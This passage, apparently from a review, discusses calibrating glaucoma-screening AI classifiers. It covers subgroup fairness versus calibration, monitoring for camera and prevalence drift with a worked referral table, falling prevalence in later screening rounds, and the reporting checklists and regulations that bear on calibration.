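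No published study seems to report calibration by ancestry, age or short-sightedness for a glaucoma classifier that reads only photographs. The available results use other measures. *GlaucomaMarker* (2026) describes a model that links photographs to written descriptions, and reports AUCs of 0.899 for White patients and 0.920 for Black patients for one version. It leaves out the Hispanic and mixed-race groups, which had only 4 and 8 images. Similar AUCs suggest that the model ranks patients about equally well within each group, but its scores could still be double what they should be in one group. In PAPILA, Hemelings and colleagues found that G-RISK's scores rose with age but had almost no correlation with the length of the eye, which is greater in short-sighted people. Glaucoma also becomes more common with age, so the rise may be correct, but the correlation doesn't show whether the scores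 rise by the right amount.

*Fair-Eye Net* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2026) combines photographs with OCT, visual fields and clinical data. Its average predicted risk rose from about 0.36 at ages 30 to 50 to 0.58 at ages 70 to 90. Wei, Yao and colleagues take this rise as a sign that the output is plausible, because glaucoma risk increases with age. A calibration check would compare each average with the share of people in that age group who had glaucoma, and in a general population 0.36 would be far too high.

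Wei and colleagues also report that their fairness method cut the difference in the share of cases missed between racial groups from 12.3 to 3.3 percentage points. Reducing this gap is worthwhile, but it is a different aim from calibration. Suppose glaucoma affects 2% of one group and 6% of another, and the example network is perfectly calibrated in both. A 5% risk threshold would then miss 22% of cases in the first group and 11% in the second. Closing that gap would require using different risk thresholds for the two groups or deliberately miscalibrating the scores in one of them.

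### Monitoring over time

The clinic can run some checks without knowing patients' diagnoses. Every month, it can track the share of people referred, the average score and the share of unusable photographs for each camera. It can also keep a few hundred old photographs and run them through the software after each update. If their scores change, the old recalibration may no longer apply. Before replacing a camera, the clinic can photograph about a hundred people with both cameras and compare the logits.

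Other checks use the diagnoses of referred people, which arrive weeks or months later. The table shows what the example network would do in a month with 1,000 people screened, a usual prevalence of 3% and a 5% threshold.

| Change | People referred | PPV | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 104 | 24% | 5 |
| New camera raises every logit by 0.5 | 142 | 18% | 4 |
| New camera lowers every logit by 0.5 | 75 | 30% | 7 |
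| Prevalence doubles to 6% | 127 | 39% | 11 |

By chance alone, the monthly number of referrals would nearly always fall between 75 and 133 (three standard deviations either side of 104). The camera that raises scores would therefore probably set off an alarm in its first month, whereas the fall in PPV would take about half a year to stand out. If prevalence doubled, the 127 referrals would be within the normal range, but the PPV of 39% would be clearly unusual. The camera that lowers scores is the most worrying case, because the programme would miss more cases while fewer referrals and a higher PPV made it look better. A clinic can measure missed cases directly only by examining people with low scores, so it should keep examining a random sample of these people every year.

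A successful programme also lowers the prevalence of glaucoma in its later rounds. Zeppieri, Gagliano and colleagues (2025), in *Augmented Decisions*, cite estimates that about 0.26% of adults develop one of the two main types of glaucoma each year. If the first round finds 248 of 300 cases among 10,000 people, and those patients move to specialist care, 52 cases remain. About 50 more develop over the next two years, so a second round then would have a prevalence of about 1% instead of 3%. A correction fitted in the first round would make the predicted odds of glaucoma in the second about three times too high. The 52 missed cases are also likely to get low scores again, so correcting for prevalence alone may not be enough.

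### What studies report and what regulators ask

Published studies rarely give buyers the information they need. Zeppieri and colleagues found calibration results in only 3 of 14 studies of AI for glaucoma imaging, and external validation in 5. Lee's meta-analysis of 48 studies pools sensitivity, specificity, likelihood ratios and AUC but no measure of calibration.

*AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* (Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) checked 19 early clinical studies against DECIDE-AI, a reporting checklist for small trials of AI in live use. On average, the studies reported 85% of the general items but only 30% of the AI-specific ones. None cited the checklist, although some were published before it. A study could follow the checklist fully without reporting a calibration curve, because no item mentions one. The checklist does call for reporting any change made to the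 system during a study, which would include recalibration.

TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for prediction model studies, is more useful here. Researchers who follow it report how they measured both calibration and discrimination, give results for important subgroups, and describe any recalibration. Riley and colleagues point out that the original TRIPOD already included calibration and a sample size justification, but that studies often neglect calibration. Otabor and colleagues followed TRIPOD+AI in their heart study. They reported the mean score, prevalence, slope and Brier score for each condition, and checked performance by sex, age, ethnicity, care setting and recording settings. A glaucoma study could use this format almost unchanged. STARD-AI, published in 2025, covers diagnostic accuracy studies and deals mainly with how a test's results compare with a reference standard. It is most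 relevant to glaucoma software that outputs only "refer" or "do not refer".

Regulators ask for evidence of performance and monitoring, but do not set a maximum calibration error. In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its British and Canadian counterparts published principles of good machine learning practice that call for testing under clinically relevant conditions and monitoring after release. The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to state each system's accuracy in its instructions and monitor it once it is on the market. A manufacturer could satisfy such rules with sensitivity and specificity alone, so a clinic that wants calibrated scores has to ask for them in its contract.

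Recalibrating a classifier can count as a change to a medical device. The FDA lets manufacturers describe planned changes in advance and make them later without a new application, and such a plan could cover local recalibration. Before the silent run, a clinic should agree with the manufacturer on who may change the scores and whether the manufacturer will announce software updates early enough for the clinic to test them.
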